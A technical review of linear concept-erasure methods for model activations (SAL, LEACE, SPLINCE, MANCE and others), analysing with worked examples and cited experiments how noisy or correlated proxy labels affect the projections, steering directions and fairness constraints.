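Zero covariance isn't necessary if a researcher only wants a direction that doesn't respond to z when y stays the same. Within each target group, the covariance of x with z is 0.09·v_z, with no v_y term. Projecting out this within-group vector removes v_z and leaves v_y intact. The remaining score still has a correlation of 0.8 with z, but only because y is correlated with z. This method needs labels for both concepts and does not achieve linear erasure.

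### Keeping the target's covariance

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to reduce collateral loss while keeping linear erasure. Their method is SPLINCE, which an earlier version of the paper calls SPLICE. It adds a second condition to LEACE. With t = Cov(x, y), the map must satisfy

P·s = 0 and P·t = t

SPLINCE removes the activations' covariance with the confounding concept and leaves their covariance with the target unchanged. Among all linear maps that meet both conditions, it changes the activations least. A solution exists as long as s and t are not parallel.

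For two-valued concepts, SPLINCE has the same general form as before, with

g = Σ⁻¹(s − k·t), where k = sᵀΣ⁻¹t/(tᵀΣ⁻¹t)

This choice makes gᵀt = 0, so the number that the map computes from each activation has no covariance with y. Subtracting a multiple of that number therefore leaves the activations' covariance with y unchanged.

The methods have very different effects on the direction learned for y. In the running example without noise, the results are:

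| Projection | Difference of means for y afterwards | Angle from v_y |
|---|---|---|
| None | v_y + 0.80·v_z | 39° |
| SAL | 0.22·v_y − 0.18·v_z | 39° on the other side |
| LEACE | 0.36·v_y | 0° |
| SPLINCE | v_y + 0.80·v_z | 39° |

SAL overcorrects, so steering along its direction would add the target but also push z down. LEACE gives the right direction here, but noise tilts it towards SAL's, to v_y − 0.8·σ²/(σ² + 0.09)·v_z before rescaling. SPLINCE returns the contaminated direction unchanged, because its second condition preserves the difference of means. It can therefore edit activations, but it can't clean a direction that a researcher will use on unedited activations.

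SPLINCE doesn't recover any lost information either. Like the other two projections, it leaves only the combination of coordinates y − 0.8·z. That combination is about 3.6 times as large as under LEACE, but the noise in it grows too.

Holstege and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If two projections, A and B, remove the same directions, they have the same kernel. When A maps two activations to the same place, their difference lies in the kernel, so B also maps them to the same place. An invertible linear map therefore converts A's outputs into B's, and any linear classifier on A's outputs has a counterpart on B's outputs that gives every example the same score. If training minimises a loss that depends only on the scores and has a unique minimum, the classifiers trained on A's and B's outputs make the same predictions.

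A penalty on large weights breaks this equivalence, because a classifier needs smaller weights to use a signal that the projection has enlarged. The equivalence also fails when the later layers stay fixed. SPLINCE can help in both cases, which Holstege and colleagues tested.

They tested the penalised case on the biographies again, with "professor" as the target and gender as the concept to remove. They varied how often the two agreed in training, then tested on data where the two were unrelated. SPLINCE had higher accuracy than SAL and LEACE when the training correlation was strong. At 90% agreement, the squared length of the target's covariance fell to 0.07 of its original value under LEACE and 0.001 under SAL, compared with about 0.08 and 0.05 in the noise-free running example at the same agreement. As the theorem predicts, the difference in accuracy disappeared when the penalty was weak.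 The methods were also indistinguishable after retraining on the full data set of 28 professions, where gender and profession are less strongly related.

Holstege and colleagues kept the later layers fixed and edited the last-layer activations of Llama models as the models completed sentences about people in various jobs. They wanted the choice between "he" and "she" to depend on factual gender, as with "waitress", and not on stereotypes, as with "nurse". The table gives the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a job's stereotype or factual score rises by one unit, where 1 means no effect.

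| Projection | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, factual | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes. SPLINCE kept the most factual information, but the factual effect still rose by half in one model and fell by almost a third in the other. Preserving a covariance in the activations evidently doesn't preserve how the model uses the information. In a separate test of working out whom a pronoun refers to, SPLINCE beat the other projections in two of three Llama models, but its accuracy fell as Holstege and colleagues applied it to more layers. They have no theory of when preserving the target's covariance is the best choice.

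### Nonlinear information and full independence

A nonlinear classifier can often still detect a concept after linear erasure. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested this in *MANCE* by training a small neural network on the erased activations, across 13 language models and three concepts (sycophancy, gender and response safety). After LEACE, the network's accuracy was on average more than 18 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common class would give.

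Full independence from z would rule this out, but when y and z are strongly correlated, it also removes most of the information needed to predict y. In the running example, a prediction of y that is independent of z matches z only half of the time. Since y differs from z on 10% of examples, that prediction can be correct at most 60% of the time, whether the method is linear or not.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a more general limit on the total information that can survive. If the edited activation x′ depends only on x and is independent of z, then

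I(x′; x) = I(x′; x | z) ≤ H(x | z)

Here I is the information that two variables share, and H is the uncertainty that remains about x once z is known. The result assumes that activations take finitely many values and that no value occurs both with and without z. The noise-free running example meets these conditions. Its activations carry about 1.47 bits, of which an edit that removes z can keep at most 0.47. An edit could reach this limit by keeping only whether y and z agree. But agreement is equally likely with and without the target, so this edit would keep as much information as possible and still lose all the information about y, which the researcher needs.

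Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, require independence only among examples with the same y. This is the nonlinear counterpart of projecting out the within-group covariance, and it avoids the 60% limit. Their method adjusts predictions and leaves the activations alone. It starts from a full classifier, which predicts y from everything in x, and a second classifier that predicts y from the confounding concept alone. For each possible value of y, it computes

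P(y) × (full classifier's probability) / (confound-only classifier's probability)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that the full classifier gives the target a probability of 0.95 for an example with z. The confound-only classifier gives 0.9, because 90% of examples with z have the target. The odds are 19 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the adjusted odds are 19/9, or a probability of about 0.68. The rest of the activation favours the target only moderately, and most of the original confidence came from z.

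The formula is exact if x splits into two parts that are independent given y, one of which is the confounding concept, and if both classifiers are ideal. Xu and colleagues tested it on two fairness data sets by measuring how much predictions still depended on a sensitive attribute among people with the same true outcome. On the Adult census data, this measure fell from 0.20 to 0.12 and accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.6%. A method that trained a new model did better on both, with 0.07 and 84.0%. On German credit data, the measure fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.4%. The adjustment needs no retraining, but it relies on a full classifier that has learned to use all the relevant features. Its output is a prediction of y, so it doesn't help a researcher who needs a direction for steering.

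Avitan and colleagues propose MANCE, which edits the activations themselves. It trains a nonlinear probe for the concept and finds the direction that would change the probe's output fastest for each activation. It keeps only the part of that direction along which nearby natural activations vary, and moves the activation a small step along it. After every eight rounds of steps, it trains a new probe, because removing the most obvious signal can expose a weaker one. Keeping the edited activations close to natural ones is meant to preserve more of their other information.

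To compare methods, Avitan and colleagues limited how far accuracy could fall on a second concept, such as profession when erasing gender. The table gives the average accuracy above the majority guess and, in brackets, how many of the 39 settings stayed within each limit.

| Method | Loss of at most 1 point | Loss of at most 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 2.0 (39) |
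| LEACE, then MANCE | 1.4 (38) | 1.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |
| MANCE++ with unrestricted steps | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) |

MANCE++ runs LEACE first, then removes the largest differences between the classes' covariances, and then runs MANCE. The last row supports staying close to natural activations, because unrestricted steps left more of the concept in place and damaged the second concept more. Most of the improvement came from gender and safety, since linear methods had already removed sycophancy.

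These results don't show that the concept is gone. The probe that guides MANCE and the network that tests it are both small neural networks, and a different kind of classifier might recover more of the concept. Avitan and colleagues also chose the best round for each setting using the same test scores they report. This favours methods with many rounds over LEACE, which has only one. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

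## What label errors do to a fitted projection

With a proxy label p, a researcher estimates Cov(x, p) instead of s = Cov(x, z) and builds the projection from that vector. The projection depends only on the vector's direction, so label errors affect the projection only if they change that direction.

### Unrelated errors change only the length

Suppose a share α of the examples without z get the label 1, and a share β of the examples with z get the label 0. If the errors are unrelated, these rates are the same for every activation, so

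E[p | x, z] = α + (1 − α − β)·z = α + c·z

The constant α adds nothing to a covariance, which leaves

Cov(x, p) = c·s

In the running example, this vector is 0.6·(0.20·v_y + 0.25·v_z) = 0.12·v_y + 0.15·v_z, which points in the same direction as s. Rescaling s or g doesn't change the projection P = I − s·gᵀ/(gᵀs), because the scale factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. The label errors only rescale g in SAL, where g = s, and in LEACE, where g = Σ⁻¹s and Σ doesn't depend on the labels. The same holds for SPLINCE if the target labels are correct. With unlimited data, the projection therefore satisfies P·s = 0 and removes all linear information about the true z, even though a fifth of the labels are wrong.

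For a concept with several values, let H be the matrix of probabilities that each true value receives each label. The covariance matrix of the activations with the labels is their covariance matrix with the true values, multiplied by H. If H has an inverse, both covariance matrices span the same directions, so LEACE removes the same subspace. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, note that H has an inverse if every value keeps its correct label more than half the time. SAL also removes the same subspace if it removes all of these directions. If it removes only the top few, label errors may change which ones it removes.

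Balancing a training set on the same proxy left 83% of the gap in z. A projection of the within-group covariance avoids this problem, because the proxy gives 0.6·0.09·v_z = 0.054·v_z, which points exactly along v_z.

The shrinkage result comes from research on classifiers trained with flipped labels. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) gives a short proof for the case where both flip rates equal ρ. The corrupted data are a mixture of correctly labelled data, with weight 1 − ρ, and mislabelled data, with weight ρ. The two parts have opposite mean directions, so the mean direction of the mixture is the correctly labelled one multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) shows that the weights of a least-squares classifier shrink by the same factor.

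With unequal flip rates, the factor is c, as in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016). Unequal rates also add a multiple of the average activation to a label-weighted mean, but not to a covariance, because computing a covariance subtracts the average.

Classifiers trained with other losses don't have this protection. Van Rooyen and colleagues show this with three points, (1, 0), (0.5, 2.5) and (0.5, −0.5), all in the positive class. They trained linear classifiers without a constant term on 800 examples. With 20% of labels flipped, a classifier trained with the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, got 21% of test examples wrong on average. With 40% flipped, it got 42% wrong. A classifier based on the label-weighted mean made no mistakes at either rate.

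A cited theorem extends this failure to every loss in a broad convex family, including the logistic loss. The example is artificial, and adding a constant term would solve it. On the standard iris data, the hinge classifier's error was only 6% with 20% of the labels flipped, though it reached 35% with 40% flipped. Strong penalties on large weights also bring these classifiers close to the mean-based one. But the shrinkage result doesn't hold in general for a projection that takes its direction from a trained probe, as iterative nullspace projection does.

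### The cost in examples

The result above assumes unlimited data. With n examples, sampling noise tilts the estimated vector, and a shorter vector tilts more easily. To see by how much, take any unit vector u at a right angle to s. The sideways error along u is the average of n products

(u·x)·(p − ½)

with u·x measured from its mean. Since p is 0 or 1, (p − ½)² is always ¼, so this average has a variance of Var(u·x)/(4n). The true label z gives the same variance. The sideways error is therefore equally large with either label, but the vector itself is only 0.6 times as long with the proxy. The tangent of the angular error grows by 1/c. Since sampling errors shrink with the square root of n, reaching the same accuracy takes

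1/c² = 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8

times as many examples. This calculation assumes that the examples are independent, that both labels equal 1 half of the time and that n is large enough for the estimated length to be stable.

When one label is more common than the other, label errors multiply the required number of examples by 1/R², provided that the sideways noise doesn't depend on the label. If only one example in ten had z, the same 20% flip rates would multiply that number by about 5.9.

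Suppose the activations have 4,000 dimensions and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. With 1,000 correctly labelled examples, the angle between the estimated direction and s is typically about 17 degrees. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the angle is about 28 degrees, and reducing it to 17 takes 2,800 examples. After an orthogonal projection, the remaining covariance with z is the length of s times the sine of the angle, which is 30% of the original at 17 degrees and 46% at 28.

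These remainders show that the number of examples can matter more than the error rate. For estimating this direction, 100 proxy labels with a 20% flip rate are worth 36 gold labels. If each costs a hundredth as much as a gold label, a researcher with a fixed budget gets a far more accurate direction from proxy labels, as long as their errors are unrelated.

Correct labels don't guarantee erasure on new data either. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, note that LEACE equalises the class means only on the data used to fit it. They rescale the activations so that each dimension has about the same variance within a class. After this rescaling, if the concept's signal is strong compared with the estimation error, the squared difference between the class means that remains on new data after erasure grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions.

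By the argument above, flipped labels raise this remainder to the order of d/(c²n). Only more labels for z can reduce it, because the sideways error comes from estimating Cov(x, p). LEACE also needs the covariance matrix Σ, but this can be estimated from any number of unlabelled activations.

### When c approaches zero

The cost rises slowly at first and then very steeply:

| Labels flipped | c | Examples needed, relative to correct labels |
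|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

At a 50% error rate, c is zero and the label is unrelated to the activation, so the estimated vector is sampling noise. Projecting it out removes one arbitrary direction out of thousands, which does little damage but leaves z in place. Above 50%, c is negative and the vector points in the opposite direction. The projection is still correct because it doesn't depend on the vector's sign or length. Labels that are wrong 80% of the time therefore work as well for projection as labels that are right 80% of the time, but a steering vector built from the mostly wrong labels would push activations the wrong way.

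In practice, a small c also causes a problem that more data can't fix. Real labels usually have at least a slight related error, which adds a vector r to the estimate, making it c·s + r. A short r hardly changes the estimate's direction when c = 0.9, but when c = 0.1 the same r is nine times as large relative to c·s.

### Related errors turn the direction

Any proxy can be split into its best linear prediction from z and a remainder:

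p = a + c·z + e

where e is uncorrelated with z. Then Cov(x, p) = c·s + r, with r = Cov(x, e). Unrelated errors make r zero. If a projection removes Cov(x, p), every remaining score w·x is uncorrelated with p, so

c·Cov(w·x, z) = −Cov(w·x, e)

The score is therefore correlated with the true z to the extent that it is correlated with the proxy's errors, but with the opposite sign. If the proxy marks z as present too often when the target is present, a score that rises with the target and with those errors will fall as z rises.

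Suppose a rater partly confuses the two concepts. When y and z agree, the label is always right. When they disagree, the rater reports y half of the time:

| y | z | Examples | Proxy label 1 | Proxy label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | 450 | 0 | 450 |

The label is wrong on 5% of the examples. Its covariance with both z and y is 0.475 − 0.25 = 0.225. Without other noise, the projection therefore removes 0.225·(v_y + v_z), leaving the score y − z instead of y − 0.8·z. This score has a correlation of −0.32 with z, when it should be 0, and its correlation with y falls from 0.60 to 0.32.

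The identity gives the same result. Here c = 0.225/0.25 = 0.9, so the covariance of e with y is 0.225 − 0.9·0.20 = 0.045. The covariance of y − z with the true z is therefore −0.045/0.9 = −0.05, which a direct calculation confirms.

Randomly flipping 5% of the labels also gives c = 0.9 and R² = 0.81, but it leaves no residual correlation. Given enough data, even flipping 20% at random leaves none. A label's correlation with z is therefore no better than its accuracy for predicting how much harm its errors do.

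The label errors damage the target more than you would expect from the correlations. With correct labels and no noise, a threshold on y − 0.8·z recovers the target perfectly. With the label errors, the score becomes y − z, which is 0 whenever the two concepts agree, so it carries no information about y on 90% of the examples. The best possible guess from it is right 55% of the time. LEACE also loses its advantage for cleaning a steering direction. After LEACE with correct labels, the difference of means for y is 0.36·v_y. With the label errors, it is 0.1·(v_y − v_z), which is 45 degrees from v_y.

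The result depends on how often the rater reports y when the concepts disagree:

| Labels wrong | Surviving score | Correlation with z | Correlation with y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | y − 0.80·z | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2% | y − 0.88·z | −0.12 | 0.50 |
| 5% | y − z | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10% | y − 1.25·z | −0.60 | 0 |

In the last row, the proxy is y itself, so the projection removes the target. These errors do so much harm because they all fall on the few examples where y and z differ. If 5% of the labels were wrong, all on examples where y and z agree, the surviving score would have a correlation of only 0.04 with z.

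### Estimating the direction within target groups

Errors like this rater's depend only on the target y and the concept z, not on anything else in the activation. Among examples with the same y, they are therefore unrelated errors, and the shrinkage result applies within each group. When y = 1, the rater always reports z when it is present and also reports it half of the time when it is absent, so c is 0.5. The within-group covariance shrinks from 0.09·v_z to 0.045·v_z but keeps its direction.

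A formula from He and colleagues explains why the overall covariance does worse. It splits s into the average within-group covariance and a part due to the correlation between y and z. In the running example, the first part is 0.09·v_z and the second is 0.20·v_y + 0.16·v_z. The rater's errors halve the first part and increase the second by an eighth, so s turns towards v_y.

He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE, a version of LEACE that removes only the within-group covariances. They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the target and a chest tube as the concept to remove. A tube was present in 39% of the images with a collapsed lung and 1% of the others. TC-LEACE restored most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE. Experts had labeled the tubes by marking them in the images, so the experiment doesn't show how the method performs with a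 confused rater. Like any within-group projection, TC-LEACE leaves z predictable through y.

Estimating within groups can make the result worse when label errors depend on a third feature. Suppose half of the texts are short, length is unrelated to y and z, and a keyword rule misses z in 40% of the short texts that have it. The rule is wrong on 10% of all texts. If length contributes its own perpendicular unit vector, the overall covariance with the proxy turns about 11 degrees towards the length direction. The average within-group covariance turns about 35 degrees, because the error vector is the same but the signal is much weaker. TC-LEACE would avoid that tilt by removing both groups' vectors separately, but it would remove all of the length information as well as z. The best method therefore depends on what the errors are related to.

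### Experiments with imperfect concept labels

A direct test of these results would be to flip labels for z at a known rate, fit LEACE or SAL on the noisy labels, and measure how well new probes predict the true z. No published experiment seems to do this. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) notes that methods like LEACE and SAL mostly rely on explicit labels for the concept.

Shao and colleagues came closest to testing label errors when they tested SAL with few labels. They removed a protected attribute from representations using labels for 5% of the training data, or 5,000 examples, and then trained a sentiment classifier on the result. SAL reduced bias slightly less than it did with all the labels, and sentiment accuracy hardly changed. When they used iterative nullspace projection instead, the sentiment classifier became nearly random.

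If the shrinkage result holds, using only 5% of the labels reduces precision as much as keeping all of them and flipping about 39% at random, because c² is about 0.05 at that error rate. The test therefore suggests that SAL can tolerate many unrelated errors when it has about 100,000 examples, but it provides no evidence about related errors.

*Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (2023) describes how to remove a protected attribute without knowing which attribute record belongs to which text. Its algorithm, AMSAL, alternates between matching records to texts and finding the directions that best fit the match, then removes those directions. Because AMSAL uses the representations to choose the labels, the label errors almost certainly depend on the representations. The method reduced bias "in many cases", so such labels can still be useful, though not reliably.

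Anderson and colleagues found that difference-of-means steering vectors mostly withstood corruption of up to 10–20% of the training data, but that larger amounts could affect them dramatically. The finding covers several kinds of corruption, including some that change the vector's direction. Steering also depends on the vector's length, so even purely random label flips weaken the steering effect unless the researcher rescales the vector.

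Other experiments flip concept labels at known rates but train whole networks on them. They don't test projections. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a set of concepts from an image, such as the colour of a bird's back, and then predicts the class from those concepts. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each concept label independently before training. The table shows their results for CUB, a data set with 200 bird species and 112 concepts:

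| Concept labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Concept alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 71.8% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 58.4% |

The alignment score measures how closely the learned representations match the true concepts. On AwA2, a data set of animals, flipping 40% of the labels reduced class accuracy from 86.5% to 41.9%.

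These errors are unrelated by construction, but they still do great harm. One likely reason is that a large network can fit individual wrong labels, whereas a covariance averages over them. The errors also affect how the model predicts species from concepts. When Park and colleagues corrected every concept by hand at test time, the model trained on correct labels identified 99.8% of the birds, but the one trained with 40% of labels flipped identified only 53.1%.

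The damage was very uneven. With 40% flips, accuracy was 39.6% for the roughly 23% of concepts that lost more than average, compared with 98.6% for the rest. Park and colleagues suggest that rare concepts suffer most, because flipping makes every concept appear about equally often in the labels. This agrees with the sample-size calculation above. At 40% flips, R² is 0.04 for a concept present in half of the examples but about 0.015 for one present in a tenth of them. When a researcher projects out several concepts with the same proxy, the rarest will therefore probably need the most labels.

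Natural labelling errors are probably less evenly spread than these flips. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit of the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The audit found wrong labels on 12% of the animal images, and on more than 90% in some classes. When the error rate varies this much with the kind of image, the errors depend on the activation. Standard training methods such as random cropping add more errors, because a crop may remove a bird's tail from the picture but leave the label for the tail.

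### Fairness constraints with noisy group labels

Research on fair classification has studied flipped labels more thoroughly. In that research, z is a protected attribute, such as sex or race, and a constraint requires a classifier to treat groups alike, for example by approving the same proportion of each group. The results concern the classifier's outputs and do not guarantee anything about the linear information left after a projection.

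In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that satisfy a fairness constraint on the labelled groups. They proved that such a classifier violates the constraint on each true group by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of data in the true and labelled groups, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. If the label errors leave the group's size unchanged, this distance is at most the share of its members with a wrong label.

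The bound can be exact, as it is in the confused rater example. A classifier that approves only the 50 examples with z but without the target approves 25 of the 500 labelled as having z and 25 of the 500 labelled as lacking it, or 5% of each. It actually approves 10% of the examples with z and none of the others. Each of these true rates differs from the overall approval rate of 5% by five percentage points, which equals the 5% label error rate.

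A similar bound on covariance limits the residual correlation after a projection much less tightly. The same 5% of label errors left the score with a correlation of −0.32 with z, because the projection had also removed most of the score's variance.

The bound is far too pessimistic for unrelated errors. According to Wang and colleagues, Mozannar and colleagues showed that if the predictions are independent of the protected attribute, fairness on the noisy groups is equivalent to fairness on the true ones. The shrinkage argument similarly implies that if the label's errors are unrelated to the classifier's output, the output's covariance with the label is zero exactly when its covariance with the true group is zero.

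Unrelated label errors preserve exact equality between groups, but they can make a classifier that violates a looser constraint appear to satisfy it. Suppose a classifier approves 50% of one group and 36% of another equally large one. The ratio is 0.72, which fails a common rule that requires at least 0.8. With 20% of the group labels flipped, the measured rates are 47.2% and 38.8%, and the ratio of 0.82 passes. Celis and colleagues therefore adjust the constraints for known flip rates before applying them to noisy data.

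In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) compared 14 classifiers on four data sets, including census records and law school admissions. They flipped the label for sex with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 and used the true labels to measure the gaps between men and women in true and false positive rates. Three of the classifiers were designed to tolerate such noise, but they didn't consistently do better than ordinary fair classifiers. Two of these three, based on the methods of Wang and colleagues, had poor accuracy on all four data sets at every noise level.

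This doesn't show that ordinary methods cope well with wrong labels. Most of the fair classifiers kept the gaps small at every noise level, including 50%, where the label contains no information about sex, so at that level they can't have used the labels to do it. On two of the data sets, even classifiers without any fairness constraint had roughly equal error rates for men and women before Ghosh and colleagues added noise, so there was little unfairness to remove. All the flips were also random, so the experiments didn't test related errors, which are more damaging.

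## Subtracting what an imperfect predictor says

Unlike a projection, per-example subtraction uses each example's own label. The researcher fits a regression that predicts every entry of the activation from the proxy label p, then keeps only what the regression fails to explain:

x′ = x − [Cov(x, p)/Var(p)]·(p − E[p])

With a two-valued label, this subtraction shifts the examples labelled 1 and those labelled 0 so that both groups have the same mean activation. Neuroscientists call the method confound regression, and Snoek and colleagues preferred it to discarding participants.

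### What the labels miss

After the subtraction, the covariance with the label is

Cov(x′, p) = Cov(x, p) − Cov(x, p)·Var(p)/Var(p) = 0

This is zero however poor the labels are, so checking the result against the same labels reveals nothing. The covariance with the true concept is

Cov(x′, z) = s − Cov(x, p)·Cov(p, z)/Var(p)

If the errors are unrelated, Cov(x, p) = c·s and Cov(p, z) = c·Var(z), so

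Cov(x′, z) = [1 − c²·Var(z)/Var(p)]·s = (1 − R²)·s

In the running example, R² is 0.36, so 64% of the covariance with z remains. A projection computed from the same labels removed all of it.

The subtraction moves all the examples labelled 1 by the same amount, although a fifth of them don't have z. More examples don't help, because each new label is as unreliable as the old ones.

The regression finds the right direction, since its coefficients, 0.48·v_y + 0.60·v_z, are parallel to s. But the subtraction uses each activation's label to determine which way to move it along this direction, so one activation in five moves the wrong way.

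| Labels flipped | R² | Covariance with z that remains | Direction learned for y afterwards, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% | v_y |
| 5% | 0.81 | 19% | v_y + 0.32·v_z |
| 10% | 0.64 | 36% | v_y + 0.49·v_z |
| 20% | 0.36 | 64% | v_y + 0.67·v_z |
| 40% | 0.04 | 96% | v_y + 0.79·v_z |

The directions in the last column are the same as those from a training set balanced on the proxy. Subtraction and balancing both compare examples with the target to examples without it that have the same label, so neither accounts for the variation in z within each label. With correct labels, subtraction gives a difference of means of 0.36·v_y however noisy the activations are, whereas noise tilts the direction from LEACE. Subtraction is therefore better than LEACE for cleaning a steering direction when the labels are correct, but it is much worse when a fifth of them are wrong at random.

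Label errors that depend on y can reverse this ranking. The rater who confused the two concepts was wrong on 5% of examples, and after LEACE with those labels, the direction learned for y was 45 degrees from v_y. Subtraction with the same labels gives 0.19·v_y − 0.01·v_z, which is 3 degrees from v_y. When y and z disagree, this rater's label matches each one half the time, so it accounts for almost all of the correlation between them. However, the activations still contain z after the subtraction. Without noise, the score along v_z has a correlation of 0.44 with z, so these labels would be adequate for cleaning a direction but not for erasure.

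The 1 − R² result also applies to numerical scores, such as a rating from 0 to 100, if their errors are unrelated to the activation. The errors in a language model's rating of a text probably are related to the activation, because both the rating and the activation depend on the text's wording.

### Controlling for a noisy measurement

Epidemiologists call the effect that remains after an imperfect adjustment *residual confounding*. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and in their simulation temperature explains the whole correlation. Over 120 simulated days, sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot the day felt reduced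 it only to 0.33, which was still statistically significant.

The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, so 40% of their variance came from the true temperature. This share equals R², so adjusting for the ratings should leave about 60% of the covariance between sales and deaths. The correlation falls slightly less than the covariance because the adjustment also removes some of the variance of sales and deaths. The adjusted analysis showed a spurious connection in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

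A larger sample makes such false positives more common. The connection that survives the adjustment really is present in the measured data, and more data makes it easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test with a nominal error rate of 5% would report an effect that the confound fully explains:

| Sample size | Correlations with the confound | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
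|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The false positives increase down the table even though the confound gets weaker. Effect size estimates are also inaccurate. In one case with 100 observations, the true partial correlation was 0.01 but the average estimate was 0.22.

Westfall and Yarkoni also found that the false positive rate peaks at moderate reliability and returns to 5% as reliability approaches zero, because very unreliable measurements hide every association, including the spurious ones. This pattern doesn't carry over to concept removal, where poor labels leave the activations as informative as before, and the share of z that remains only grows as R² falls.

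The problem also appears in real data. Westfall and Yarkoni reanalysed the answers of 604 people to two personality questionnaires that both measure traits such as extraversion. In ordinary regressions, the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait often seemed to predict people's behaviour independently. For the three traits that psychologists consider essentially identical in both questionnaires, this almost never happened once the model accounted for measurement error.

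Using several imperfect labels for each example can reduce the covariance that remains. If ten raters are each as unreliable as the one in the running example and make independent errors, their combined R² is about 0.85, which leaves 15% of the covariance instead of 64%. But a researcher who collects many proxies and then uses only a few loses this advantage. In *Causal Inference in Possibly Nonlinear Factor Models*, Feng (2026) simulated 250 noisy measurements of one confound. Controlling for ten of them left a bias that more data would not remove. Double Lasso, an automatic method for choosing control variables, also left such a bias because it selected relatively few of the measurements.

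### Predictors computed from the activations

The result is very different if the score comes from the activations themselves. Suppose a researcher trains a least-squares probe to predict the proxy label, and then subtracts from each activation the part that the probe's output predicts. Let q = Cov(x, p) and measure x from its mean. The probe's weights are b = Σ⁻¹q, and two lines show what the subtraction does:

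Cov(x, b·x) = Σb = q and Var(b·x) = bᵀΣb = qᵀΣ⁻¹q

x′ = x − q·(b·x)/(qᵀΣ⁻¹q) = [I − q·qᵀΣ⁻¹/(qᵀΣ⁻¹q)]·x

This is the LEACE projection with q in place of s, so unrelated label errors leave it unchanged and related errors turn it.

The probe doesn't have to be accurate. In the running example with noise of variance 1 in every direction, the best linear probe explains only 28% of the variance of z. Subtracting its output leaves none of the covariance, while subtracting labels from an outside rater with the same R² would leave 72%. A least-squares probe's mistakes are uncorrelated with every entry of the activation, so making the activations uncorrelated with the probe's output also makes them uncorrelated with the labels it was fitted to, and therefore with z. A rater's mistakes lack this property, because the label alone doesn't show how far z has moved a particular activation.

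This equivalence may not help when the probe has too few training examples. With more dimensions than examples, a least-squares probe can usually reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones. Subtracting the probe's output on those examples is then the same as subtracting the proxy label, which leaves 64% of the covariance with z. Estimating Σ from a large set of unlabelled activations largely avoids this problem, although q still contains sampling error.

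In practice, researchers often add a penalty on large weights or use logistic regression. For a probe with any weights b, the regression subtracts along Σb, which leaves

Cov(x′, z) = s − Σb·(b·s)/(bᵀΣb)

This is zero only if Σb is parallel to s. Least-squares weights satisfy this condition when the label errors are unrelated. Unpenalized logistic regression satisfies it if the labels are correct and the activations in both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, but not in general.

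A very strong penalty on the squared weights makes b parallel to s instead. In the running example with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the probe's output then has a correlation of 0.95 with z. Subtracting it leaves a covariance of −0.024·v_y + 0.019·v_z, about a tenth of the original length. Because of this small remainder, the surviving score in the plane of v_y and v_z is y − 0.97·z instead of y − 0.80·z, and its correlation with z is −0.25. The much less accurate least-squares probe left no correlation, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well subtraction will work.

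There is a simple remedy. The researcher can keep the penalised probe but subtract along q, the covariance with the labels:

x′ = x − q·(b·x)/(b·q)

If the errors are unrelated, this subtraction removes all covariance with z for any weights b with b·q ≠ 0. It is the general form of a one-dimensional erasing projection, where b is the vector of weights used to predict z.

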